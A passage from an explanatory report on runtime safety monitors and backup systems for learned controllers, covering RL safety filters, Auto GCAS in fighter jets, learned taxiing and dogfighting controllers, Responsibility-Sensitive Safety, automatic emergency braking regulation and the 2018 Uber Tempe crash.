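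In the same task, the switching filter with a simulated backup seems to have kept the craft below the limit, since the corresponding score was +2.0. Only the small penalty then applied, and interventions fell only from 137 to 108. In three dimensions, the corresponding score was −33.3, so the larger penalty probably applied, which would explain why interventions almost disappeared. Behind the gradual filters, the networks may have learned to avoid the larger penalty while still relying on the filter. If so, the team's preference for the switching filter with a formula rests partly on a side effect of the penalties rather than on when the filter intervenes.

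The team also tried recording the filter's command in the training data instead of the network's proposed command. PPO networks trained this way almost never docked, with or without the filter. One likely reason is that the data no longer show which proposals the filter rejected. With the formula-based switching filter in two dimensions, the networks' proposals drifted far outside the usable range. The average correction reached 12.8 newtons, although the thrusters can produce only 1 newton along each axis.

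If the filter is too cautious, a penalty for interventions also discourages the controller from approaching the filter's boundary, even where that boundary lies well inside the true safety boundary. It also treats each unnecessary intervention as a mistake by the controller.

### A learned switching rule for a drone

The monitor can also learn when to intervene, as Miller and colleagues' trained switching rule does. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) had earlier trained such a monitor for a simulated six-rotor drone. The drone must follow a planned route inside a box-shaped region of airspace. The backup turns off the rotors and opens a parachute, so every false alarm ends the mission.

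The monitor loses 1 point if the drone leaves the box and α points if it opens the parachute. If the parachute reliably keeps the drone inside, the expected loss from flying on equals the probability of leaving the box, so the best rule is to open the parachute roughly when this probability exceeds α. With α = 0.1, the drone keeps flying at risks of up to about 10%. Miller and colleagues use a much larger penalty to rule out this kind of trade-off.

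The simulator uses more than 250 variables, but the rule uses only nine: three distances to the edges of the box, three velocity components, two wind components and a marker for whether the parachute is open. For each option, the rule computes a weighted sum of these and chooses the option with the higher sum. Lazarus and colleagues chose this simple form because a neural network would be hard to verify.

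Training was difficult because opening the parachute is irreversible. Reinforcement learning usually tries random actions to discover their effects. If the monitor acts randomly in 1% of steps and half of those actions open the parachute, a flight of 1,000 steps has a 99% chance of ending early, so training would include almost no completed missions. The team solved this by first estimating the weights from flights supervised by a simpler rule, which opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge.

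Without a monitor, random winds pushed the drone out of the box in about a quarter of test flights. For a range of α values, the learned rule balanced parachute deployments against exits better than the fixed-distance rule did.

However, the fixed-distance rule was a weak baseline because it intervenes at the same distance from the edge whether the drone is hovering or flying towards the edge at full speed. Much of the improvement may come from using speed and wind rather than from learning, and a rule based on stopping distance would have been a harder test. The experiments also used only one planned route.

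There is no proof that the learned rule will keep the drone inside the box. Its weights reflect how this autopilot behaved on this route in these winds, so replacing the autopilot could make them wrong. The safety argument would therefore depend on which main controller is used. The rule's simple form should make it easier to verify, but Lazarus and colleagues leave the safety analysis of the complete system to future work.

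### A filter that loosens as its model improves

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes Dyna-SAuR, a method that trains a filter for systems whose equations of motion are unknown. The method repeats three stages.

First, seven neural networks learn to predict the next state from recorded data. Their predictions agree where there is plenty of data and diverge elsewhere, so the method treats the model as reliable only where the predictions nearly agree.

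Next, the filter trains entirely in simulations that use this model, where leaving the trusted region counts as a failure. In each state, the filter divides the possible commands into allowed and forbidden ones. If the controller proposes a forbidden command, the filter substitutes the nearest allowed one. The filter earns 1 point for each step without a failure, loses 100 points for a failure, and receives a small penalty for forbidding many commands.

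Finally, the controller trains behind the filter, both in the model and for 40,000 steps in the environment. The new data enlarge the trusted region, so the next filter can forbid less. The filter therefore intervenes early in the first rounds and later as the model improves. Changing the filter between rounds conflicts with the optimality theorem, which assumes a fixed filter, but the filter is fixed within each round, and the controller restarts its training in the next.

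The controller's penalty is proportional to the size of each correction, so making large corrections smaller lowers the penalty even before the controller can avoid them completely. The method trains the controller on the proposed command and the model on the corrected one, which avoids the problem the docking networks had with corrected commands.

Eisele and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In the first, a cart balancing a pole must reach position 4.1 without passing the end of the track at 4.8 or letting the pole tilt more than 0.42 radians. In the second, a two-legged walking robot with 17 state variables must keep its height and tilt within limits. Once the robot is in the air, no command can stop it from rising too high, so the filter has to act before take-off.

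Over ten training runs on each system, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three comparison methods. With the cart, it had at most one failure per run. Among the safe learning methods, it scored highest with the cart and about as high as the best with the robot. A similar method without a safety mechanism scored higher on both systems. The robot's performance also stopped improving, which the team attributes to the difficulty of expanding the trusted region with many state variables.

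When the team removed the penalty for forbidding commands in the cart task, the filter still prevented failures, but the controller scored lower. This fits the optimality result, since a safe filter can still be too restrictive for good performance.

Dyna-SAuR searches for states from which the system can avoid failure with high probability for a limited time, about 100 steps on average with the settings used. This target is weaker than a guarantee of staying in the kernel forever. If the probability of avoiding failure were 99% for each 100 steps, it would fall to 95% over 500 steps.

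Eisele and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the average time to failure. If Q is the filter's expected score, out of a maximum of 100, the average time is at least

ln((1 − Q/100)/2) / ln 0.99 steps.

A score of 50 implies an average of at least 138 steps before failure. But this bound assumes the true expected score is known, and the network only estimates it. The controller can also fail well before the average.

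Safety in the model also carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. The team checked the accuracy of five successive models of the cart. Every tested combination of state and command in the trusted region had a one-step prediction error below 0.01. This is good evidence for the cart, but the check covered only two slices of its four-dimensional state space, and small errors can accumulate over many steps. The filter may be wrong even if the model is accurate, because its training ends when the simulated runs stop getting longer on average, which doesn't prove that any particular state is safe.

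The method also needs data before it has a filter. The team collected 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the robot, using controllers with added random commands and no safety constraints. The failure counts exclude this stage, although the comparison methods that couldn't use the recorded data were given the same number of practice steps, also uncounted. On a real walking robot, 4 million unprotected steps could cause more falls than the filter later prevents, unless the data came from a simulator or a controller that was already safe.

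## Last-second recovery in aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and gives control back to the pilot. It entered service on the US Air Force's F-16s in late 2014 and now also protects the F-22 and F-35. Auto GCAS supervises human pilots, who pose much the same problem as learned controllers. Both can be highly capable, but nobody can prove that they will always fly safely.

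Auto GCAS addresses controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unaware of the danger or cannot avoid it. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. Some pilots lose their sense of which way is up, while others black out in a tight turn, when the acceleration drains blood from the brain. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) gives the average blackout as 12 seconds, followed by 15 seconds of recovery. An aircraft descending at 125 metres a second would lose 1.5 kilometres of altitude during the blackout alone.

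The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision in 2003 and found that the accident data behind it did not include flying hours, so nobody could have calculated accident rates from it. Once the hours were added, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

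### From prediction to release

Auto GCAS is a switching monitor that simulates its backup, an automatic recovery manoeuvre. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a buffer. As the margin shrinks, two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other. If the predicted path would touch the buffered terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft will clear the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

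The roll has to come first because pulling up while upside down would steepen the dive. At 250 m/s (900 km/h) in a 30-degree dive, each second of rolling costs at least 125 metres of height. If the speed v stays constant, a wings-level pull at n times the force of gravity from a dive angle γ then costs a further

(v²/g) ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1)).

For the same dive and a 5 g pull, this is 210 metres. A real case gives a rough check of the formula. In March 2021, an F-22 was diving at 42 degrees and about 800 miles an hour when its version of Auto GCAS took over at 4,520 feet above the Pacific. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* puts the jet's lowest height at 1,730 feet, so it lost 2,790 feet in the recovery. The formula gives 2,660 feet, assuming a 5 g pull and no time spent rolling.

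### Why preventing collisions comes last

The developers of the collision avoidance system ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

"Do no harm" means that the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or leave it uncontrollable. The system therefore stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, or when a component it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

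"Do not interfere" means that pilots must still be able to land, fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation. They can interrupt a recovery, start one manually or turn the system off. The off switch made pilots trust the system more, but it also made false activations a threat to the whole project. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

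The arithmetic supports this concern, because dangerous dives are rare compared with ordinary flying. Suppose a fleet flies 150,000 hours a year and the system saves two aircraft a year. One false fly-up per 1,000 hours would mean 150 a year, or 75 for every save. Most pilots would then experience the system only through false fly-ups.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots with experience of Auto GCAS. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, the arrowheads that showed when it was about to act, and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their own training. The study is qualitative, and test pilots who have watched a system work many times may trust it sooner than squadron pilots would.

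### The 1.5-second rule

To avoid nuisance activations, the developers needed to know when a competent pilot would pull up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and g-loads, and began an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated their timing, their anxiety, and how precise and aggressive the manoeuvre was. The anxiety rating helped show whether a pilot had started earlier or later than intended.

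The team measured the results as time available, which is zero when the recovery would just scrape the ground. They set a limit of 1.5 seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an activation with less time available than this counts as nuisance-free, because an attentive pilot would already have acted.

Earlier projects had used height above the ground instead. The table shows why a fixed height works badly. It assumes a speed of 250 m/s, level wings and an immediate 5 g pull:

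| Dive angle | Height lost during the pull | Height lost in the 1.5 seconds before it |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 24 m | 65 m |
| 30° | 210 m | 188 m |
| 45° | 450 m | 265 m |
| 60° | 750 m | 325 m |

A trigger at 400 metres would come far too early in the 10-degree dive and too late in the 45-degree one, but a single time limit can work for both. Lyons and colleagues add that it can also work for different aircraft, since the predicted recovery already accounts for how well each one can manoeuvre.

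The limit also restricts the buffer, since allowances for delay, navigation error and terrain-map error must all fit into the 1.5 seconds, or the system will activate before pilots think it should. This is hardest in shallow dives. Allowing for a 30-metre map error takes 0.24 seconds in the 30-degree dive but 0.69 seconds in the 10-degree one.

The study measured pilots who were deliberately flying towards the ground. In practice, pilots leave more room in turbulence or poor visibility, so 1.5 seconds is a compromise rather than a fixed feature of human judgement.

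### Two buffer settings and several ways out

Pilots can choose between two settings. The "norm" mode has buffers large enough for most flying. The "min" mode shrinks them so that pilots can fly very low without nuisance activations, but it gives less protection. Pilots can therefore accept more risk for a particular task without turning the system off.

The F-16 has enough power and agility to rely on a single recovery manoeuvre. A cargo aircraft approaching a ridge may be unable to climb over it but still be able to turn away. Experimental versions of the F-16's recovery system for cargo aircraft, small drones and other less agile aircraft therefore consider three or more manoeuvres, and the Air Force's system for preventing mid-air collisions considers nine.

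When a monitor can choose from several recovery manoeuvres, a common approach is to wait until only one still works and start it just before it stops working. Suppose a straight climb would remain possible for 2 seconds, a right turn for 3 and a left turn for 5. The monitor can then wait up to 5 seconds before starting the left turn. This gives the pilot the most freedom, and choosing from a fixed list keeps the computation small. However, the aircraft has no alternative left when the recovery starts. If the model overestimates how tightly the aircraft can turn left, it is too late to climb or turn right instead.

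### The rescue of May 2016

In May 2016, a student pilot was turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona when he lost consciousness. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. At that average rate, an aircraft loses about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

A recorded voice in the cockpit warned the student "altitude, altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times over the radio to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and began the pull-up. Hobbs and colleagues put the recovery at less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Shapiro gives the altitude as under 4,400 feet, presumably measured from sea level, and says the student would otherwise have died within four seconds.

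Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* adds that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder than the system had. The instructor could not tell whether the software or the student had saved the aircraft until he saw the head-up display recording after the flight.

### How many aircraft has it saved?

Published totals of the aircraft and pilots saved by Auto GCAS differ, partly because they date from different years. The Arizona rescue was the fourth confirmed save. AviationPros' *NAA Awards the 2018 Collier Trophy to the Auto GCAS Team* gives seven aircraft and eight pilots. Two undated pages give later totals. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and a page from Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots.

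The Air Force Safety Center and Lockheed Martin disagree about what counts as a save. The Safety Center credits the system with saving three F-22s, while Popular Science reports that Lockheed Martin accepts only one, from June 2020. In one of the disputed cases, the system sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. The Safety Center counted it because he was disoriented and would probably have continued descending without the alert. Saves are also harder to judge on the F-22 because its version of the system keeps the aircraft above a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of following the terrain, so an activation does not show that a crash was imminent.

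Automatic ground collision avoidance had saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s as of 2022, according to The Aviationist. This is the highest dated total and the best available official count, and its F-22 figure matches the Safety Center's. Later U.S. Air Force articles, such as *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), describe upgrades without giving a new total, so the current number may be higher.

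In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save about 14 F-16s over the fleet's remaining service life. By 2022 it had already been credited with saving 12, which suggests that the forecast was too low, although some of those pilots might have recovered unaided. The count also omits crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it cannot be used alone to calculate a success rate.

Lyons and colleagues describe the often-quoted figure of 98% as a design goal, the share of past accidents that the system should have been able to prevent, not a success rate measured in service. Flight tests provide more direct evidence. By 2010, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic fly-ups in 103 flights without a failure. If those tests are representative of real emergencies, the failure rate is below about 0.18% per activation, with 95% confidence.

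### Where Auto GCAS cannot help

Auto GCAS needs GPS and a terrain database, so it cannot avoid an obstacle missing from the database. A former F-16 instructor said in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that it also needs data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot act if that computer fails. He was warning against blaming the January 2026 loss of a Taiwanese F-16 on the absence of Auto GCAS before anyone knew the cause.

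A proven monitor can take years to reach a machine whose actuators it cannot command. Taiwan's older F-16s still lacked Auto GCAS because it needs digital flight controls and theirs are analogue. Taiwan asked for the system after a fatal crash in 2018 and lost two more pilots to blackouts in 2020 and 2022. In early 2026 its defence minister was aiming to equip the whole fleet by the end of 2027.

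The system gives no protection in the conditions that keep it inactive, such as low speed. An aircraft that has stalled near the ground needs intervention, but a 5 g pull would probably make the stall worse.

Pilots may also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that some might fly more aggressively, believing it will always save them, or use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can go. The design assumes that pilots fly as they did before they had the system. If they start routinely using the last 1.5 seconds, they will rely on the backup far more often, much as some networks do after training behind a filter.

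### Warnings alone

Most aircraft have only a warning system, which leaves the recovery to the crew. In a 2018 report on controlled flight into terrain, the International Air Transport Association examined 51 accidents and incidents. In 47% of them, pilots did not respond adequately to a terrain warning.

The report examined flights that had gone wrong, and a warning that works usually leaves no accident to study, so the 47% figure is not the chance that a pilot will mishandle a warning. Warnings seem to save lives. Large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal accidents of this kind a year before the first warning systems and about 2 a year in the mid-1970s. But the 47% figure shows that many of the remaining accidents happen despite a warning.

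Lyons and colleagues give three reasons why a warning may fail. False alarms reduce trust, an incapacitated or disoriented pilot cannot respond, and an alert pilot may misread the warning or fly the escape manoeuvre badly. Pilots may also disagree with the warning. In experiments with collision alerts on closely spaced parallel approaches, pilots did not follow the alert in 40% of approaches, apparently because they judged the danger by different criteria from those of the alerting system.

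If a pilot needs 2 seconds to understand a warning and act, the warning has to come more than 2 seconds before the last moment when recovery is possible, which is earlier than the pilots in the 1995 study would have pulled up. Pilots may tolerate an early voice message better than an early takeover, but a warning that leaves enough time will often sound when the pilot already has the situation under control. An automatic recovery can start later because it does not have to allow for the pilot's reaction time.

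A radio call can still wake an unconscious pilot in time. In December 2025, another Taiwanese F-16 pilot blacked out and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet, but he woke after repeated calls from his wingman and landed safely. The Arizona student also woke, but only after the software had started the recovery.

The US Navy and Marine Corps relied on warnings in their F/A-18s for years. According to Navy budget documents quoted in Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025), Auto GCAS could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades. The Marine Corps planned to add automatic recovery to its older Hornets in early 2026. That system warns the pilot first and takes over only when the pilot has missed every warning and no time remains for a human to respond. It then levels the wings and pulls up, but cannot add engine power because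 these aircraft have manual throttles.

Testers used 16 of the 64 test flights to look for false warnings and recoveries over desert and mountains. The Navy is set to install Auto GCAS on its newer Super Hornets and Growlers next, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Learned controllers on the taxiway

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, applied run time assurance to a neural network that helps steer an aircraft on the ground. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line, and the steering follows that estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the aircraft may leave the runway.

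The monitor makes its own estimate by conventional methods. It uses satellite navigation by default, switches to a simpler program that detects the painted line if the satellite signal is missing or less accurate, and uses motion sensors if neither is available. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps determine when the aircraft can resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

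The monitor uses its best estimate to predict how far off the centre line the aircraft would be after stopping. It can then command normal speed, a lower speed or a stop. Slowing down is a useful intermediate step. An aircraft braking at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s needs 25 metres to stop, and a 3-degree heading error carries it 1.3 metres sideways over that distance. From 5 m/s, it needs only 6.3 metres and drifts 0.3 metres. The lower speed also gives the network time to recover from a bad image and the monitor time to reduce its uncertainty. The aircraft therefore makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway, where stopping is a hazard.

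The team tested the design with networks they had deliberately trained badly. One had seen only morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another had seen only afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both demonstrations the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. These are useful checks of the mechanism, but they are too few to show how often the monitor would miss a failure or stop a good network. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network, which is fairly easy when there is a painted line to follow.

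Collins chose airborne collision avoidance as the next problem. In the planned design, a network proposes manoeuvres to stay well clear of other aircraft, and a monitor can switch to a conventional avoidance program. Collision avoidance is harder than taxiing because the aircraft cannot stop and the guarantee depends on assumptions about what the other aircraft will do.

### Learned controllers in fighter aircraft

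The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight controllers. Learned controllers began flying it in December 2022 in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and in September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the learned controller off, but DARPA reported in April 2024 that they had not needed to during the dogfights. These flights show that a learned controller can fly demanding manoeuvres under supervision, but they provide little evidence about late recovery because nobody had to recover the aircraft.

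A larger programme, VENOM, has put autonomy software on six F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026) reports that the software runs on top of unchanged core avionics. A human pilot commands the take-off and can override the software at any time, which shortens certification while testing expands.

A pilot with an override switch is a slow backup. If noticing a problem and taking over takes 2 seconds, even a fully alert pilot who starts in the last 1.5 seconds will be too late. The pilot can also black out while the learned controller is manoeuvring. The aircraft would therefore still need automatic recovery for the final moments.

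Auto GCAS could in principle override a learned controller, because its check depends on the predicted recovery and not on who is flying. The 1.5-second limit is harder to justify for a learned controller, which cannot feel discomfort or switch the system off. Designers could allow an earlier recovery if the mission can tolerate the interruptions. They would still have to avoid false activations near other aircraft, where a sudden pull-up could cause a collision.

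The number of activations may also change with a learned controller. With human pilots, Auto GCAS has saved one or two F-16s a year. If a learned controller triggered it once every 10 hours, a fleet flying 150,000 hours a year would have 15,000 activations. The 1,670 test fly-ups without a failure are too few to rule out about 27 failures in 15,000 activations.

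## Braking and handover in road vehicles

A road vehicle's backup can be a machine or a person. A machine can start braking within a fraction of a second, while a person who has not been driving usually needs several seconds to take over. At 20 m/s, the vehicle travels 10 metres in half a second and 60 metres in 3 seconds.

### A safe distance to the car in front

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for how much room a self-driving car must leave and what it must do when it has too little. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe distance is

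d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ is the speed of the following car and v_f the speed of the car in front. The response time ρ is the time the following car needs before it brakes, and a is the hardest it might accelerate in the meantime. Once it brakes, it slows at a rate of at least b. The car in front slows at a rate of at most B.

The first term is the distance the following car covers during the response time at its present speed, and the second is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the distance the car in front covers while braking.

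Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The terms are then:

| Term | ρ = 0.1 s | ρ = 0.5 s | ρ = 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response at present speed | 2.0 m | 10.0 m | 40.0 m |
| Acceleration during the response | 0.01 m | 0.25 m | 4.0 m |
| Braking | 51.0 m | 55.1 m | 72.0 m |
| Braking distance of the car in front | −25.0 m | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| **Safe distance** | **28.0 m** | **40.4 m** | **91.0 m** |

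A car that responded instantly would still need 25 metres, because the formula assumes that the car in front can brake twice as hard. If the following car were also guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s², it would need only 12.8 metres with a response time of half a second. In this example, stronger guaranteed braking saves more than twice as much distance as cutting the response time to a tenth of a second.

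When the gap falls below the safe distance, the following car may do anything during the response time except accelerate at more than a. It must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. This rule is a switching monitor with braking as the backup and no hysteresis.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows this rule never hits the car in front if that car brakes no harder than B and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to confirm the result for motion along a lane, and turns the proved model into code that can test simulated cars against the model.

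In traffic, the car applies the rule to each other car separately and obeys the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration. This keeps the computation small, but it works only because the requirements never conflict. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

When two cars approach each other in one lane, both have to brake, and the car on the wrong side has to brake harder. If each travels at 20 m/s with a response time of half a second, and the car on the correct side brakes at 4 m/s² and the other at 8 m/s², they need 103 metres between them.

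The guarantee holds only if the car in front brakes no harder than B. If that car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, a follower 40.4 metres behind that makes full use of its allowances hits it at 6.3 m/s. A higher B prevents this but lengthens every gap. With no limit on B, the follower has to treat the car in front as a stationary object and stay 65.4 metres back, which would make dense traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values.

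In Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the worst-case disturbance can do anything physics allows. RSS limits it to what a careful driver should have to expect, so its guarantee is weaker. RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a collision, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it.

### False stops and late stops

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras, radar or both to detect an imminent collision and brakes if the driver has not. It is the most common automatic backup system in road vehicles, and it supervises a human driver, as Auto GCAS supervises a pilot. Designers of both systems must choose between intervening late and annoying the person in control.

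The choice is difficult partly because a driver can also steer. To stop short of a stationary car, braking at 8 m/s² has to start 0.6 seconds before the collision at 10 m/s, but 1.7 seconds before it at 27.7 m/s (62 mph). Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. Below about 14 m/s, the system can therefore wait until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle. Above that speed, the system can prevent the collision completely only if it brakes while an attentive driver might still be about to change lanes.

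Sensors also cause false alarms. Suppose a car passes ten harmless objects per kilometre that could look like obstacles, such as signs, bridges and parked cars, and meets a real emergency once every 100,000 kilometres. It then passes a million of these objects for each emergency. If the system mistakes one in 100,000 of them for an obstacle in its path, it makes ten false stops for every necessary one.

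The system can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. If a false reading has a 10% chance of appearing in any one measurement, and the errors are independent, requiring three in a row reduces the chance to 0.1%. With measurements every tenth of a second, this takes 0.2 seconds longer. If a car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² starts to brake 0.2 seconds too late to stop in time, it hits the obstacle at 8 m/s. The reduction in false alarms is often smaller than this calculation suggests, because errors can persist across measurements, as when the shadow of a bridge looks much the same in three successive images.

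The field evidence favours intervention overall. AAA (2024), the American motoring association, cites government studies in which automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduced rear-end crashes between vehicles by up to 49%. Pedestrians are harder to detect. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, said in Carrier Management (2024) that the institute's research had found that existing pedestrian systems performed poorly in the dark.

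False stops are a particular concern for heavy trucks. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks that braked with no obstacle on the road, sometimes stopping completely in a travel lane. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in May 2023 that remains active. Drivers have also blamed false braking on overpass shadows and on guardrails along curves. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway that made a truck jackknife and nearly hit the median.

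These cases don't give a rate of false stops, because nobody reports how far the trucks drove without one. They show that a false stop mostly endangers the driver behind, who cannot anticipate it. With the values used above and a response time of 1 second, that driver would need a gap of 56.5 metres at 20 m/s, or 2.8 seconds of travel.

### The US rule on emergency braking

NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in May 2024. It covers new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, list its main requirements:

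- A vehicle must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead of it in its lane at speeds of up to 62 mph.
- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness.
- It must brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

At 90 mph, the system must brake but does not have to avoid the collision. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 100 metres to stop from that speed. From 62 mph it needs 48 metres, and the system must start braking at least that far from the obstacle every time.

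Most new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking (AEB). Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, says that 20 carmakers had fitted it to at least 95% of their vehicles by the end of 2023. The dispute is therefore about how well the systems must perform. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million.

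The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, sued in January 2025. It says the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology and that the 62 mph requirement in particular is unrealistic. Its head, John Bozzella, predicts that cars built to the standard would brake unpredictably and confuse drivers. The steering calculation above supports part of this argument, since complete avoidance at high speed requires early braking. The calculation doesn't show how often such braking would be unnecessary, and better prediction of the driver's intentions could make unnecessary braking less frequent.

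On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA also feared that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles in time, which would bar them from sale.

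Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, and reports by CollisionWeek and Reuters describe the two-year delay as a proposal, although the title of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests a final decision. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the proposal. The agency is also asking for comments on technical changes, and the carmakers' lawsuit is still pending.

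Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objects that the delay endangers road users while the government is speeding up approval of self-driving cars that depend on automatic braking. The tests found systems that fail in the dark, which gives supporters of the delay a reason to doubt that carmakers can meet the deadline, and gives opponents a reason to want a standard that requires the braking to work in the dark.

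### One second of deliberate delay in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the system's data and published a detailed timeline.

Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s² per second. It then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression, while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator could also take over during that second. Uber added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

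If the danger remained after one second, the system braked only if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

The table combines the NTSB's timeline with the time available, calculated from the recorded speeds for a stop at 7 m/s² with brakes that act at once:

| Time before impact | Speed | State of the system | Time available |
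|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | 4.0 s |
| 2.6 s | 19.9 m/s | Lidar data classify her as a bicycle, stationary and outside the car's path | 1.1 s |
| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | Unknown object partly in the lane; the system plans to steer around it | 0.0 s |
| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | Emergency recognised; action suppression begins | −0.2 s |
| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | Suppression ends; alert and gradual slowing | −1.1 s |

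By the time the suppression began, the car could no longer stop short of the woman within its braking limit. It had lost most of its stopping margin over the previous 4.4 seconds. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The braking limits reduced the margin further. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², on that road. Braking at that rate from the moment the system recognised the emergency, it could have stopped with less than a tenth of a second to spare. The limit on how fast the braking could build up was even more restrictive, because the system would have needed 1.4 seconds to go from zero to 7 m/s² and only 1.2 seconds remained.

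The suppression and the rule against braking for mitigation removed the chance to reduce the harm. If the car had begun braking at 7 m/s² when the emergency was recognised, it would have reached the point of impact at about 8 m/s instead of 17.4, with a fifth of the kinetic energy. It would also have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, giving the woman more time to move out of its path.

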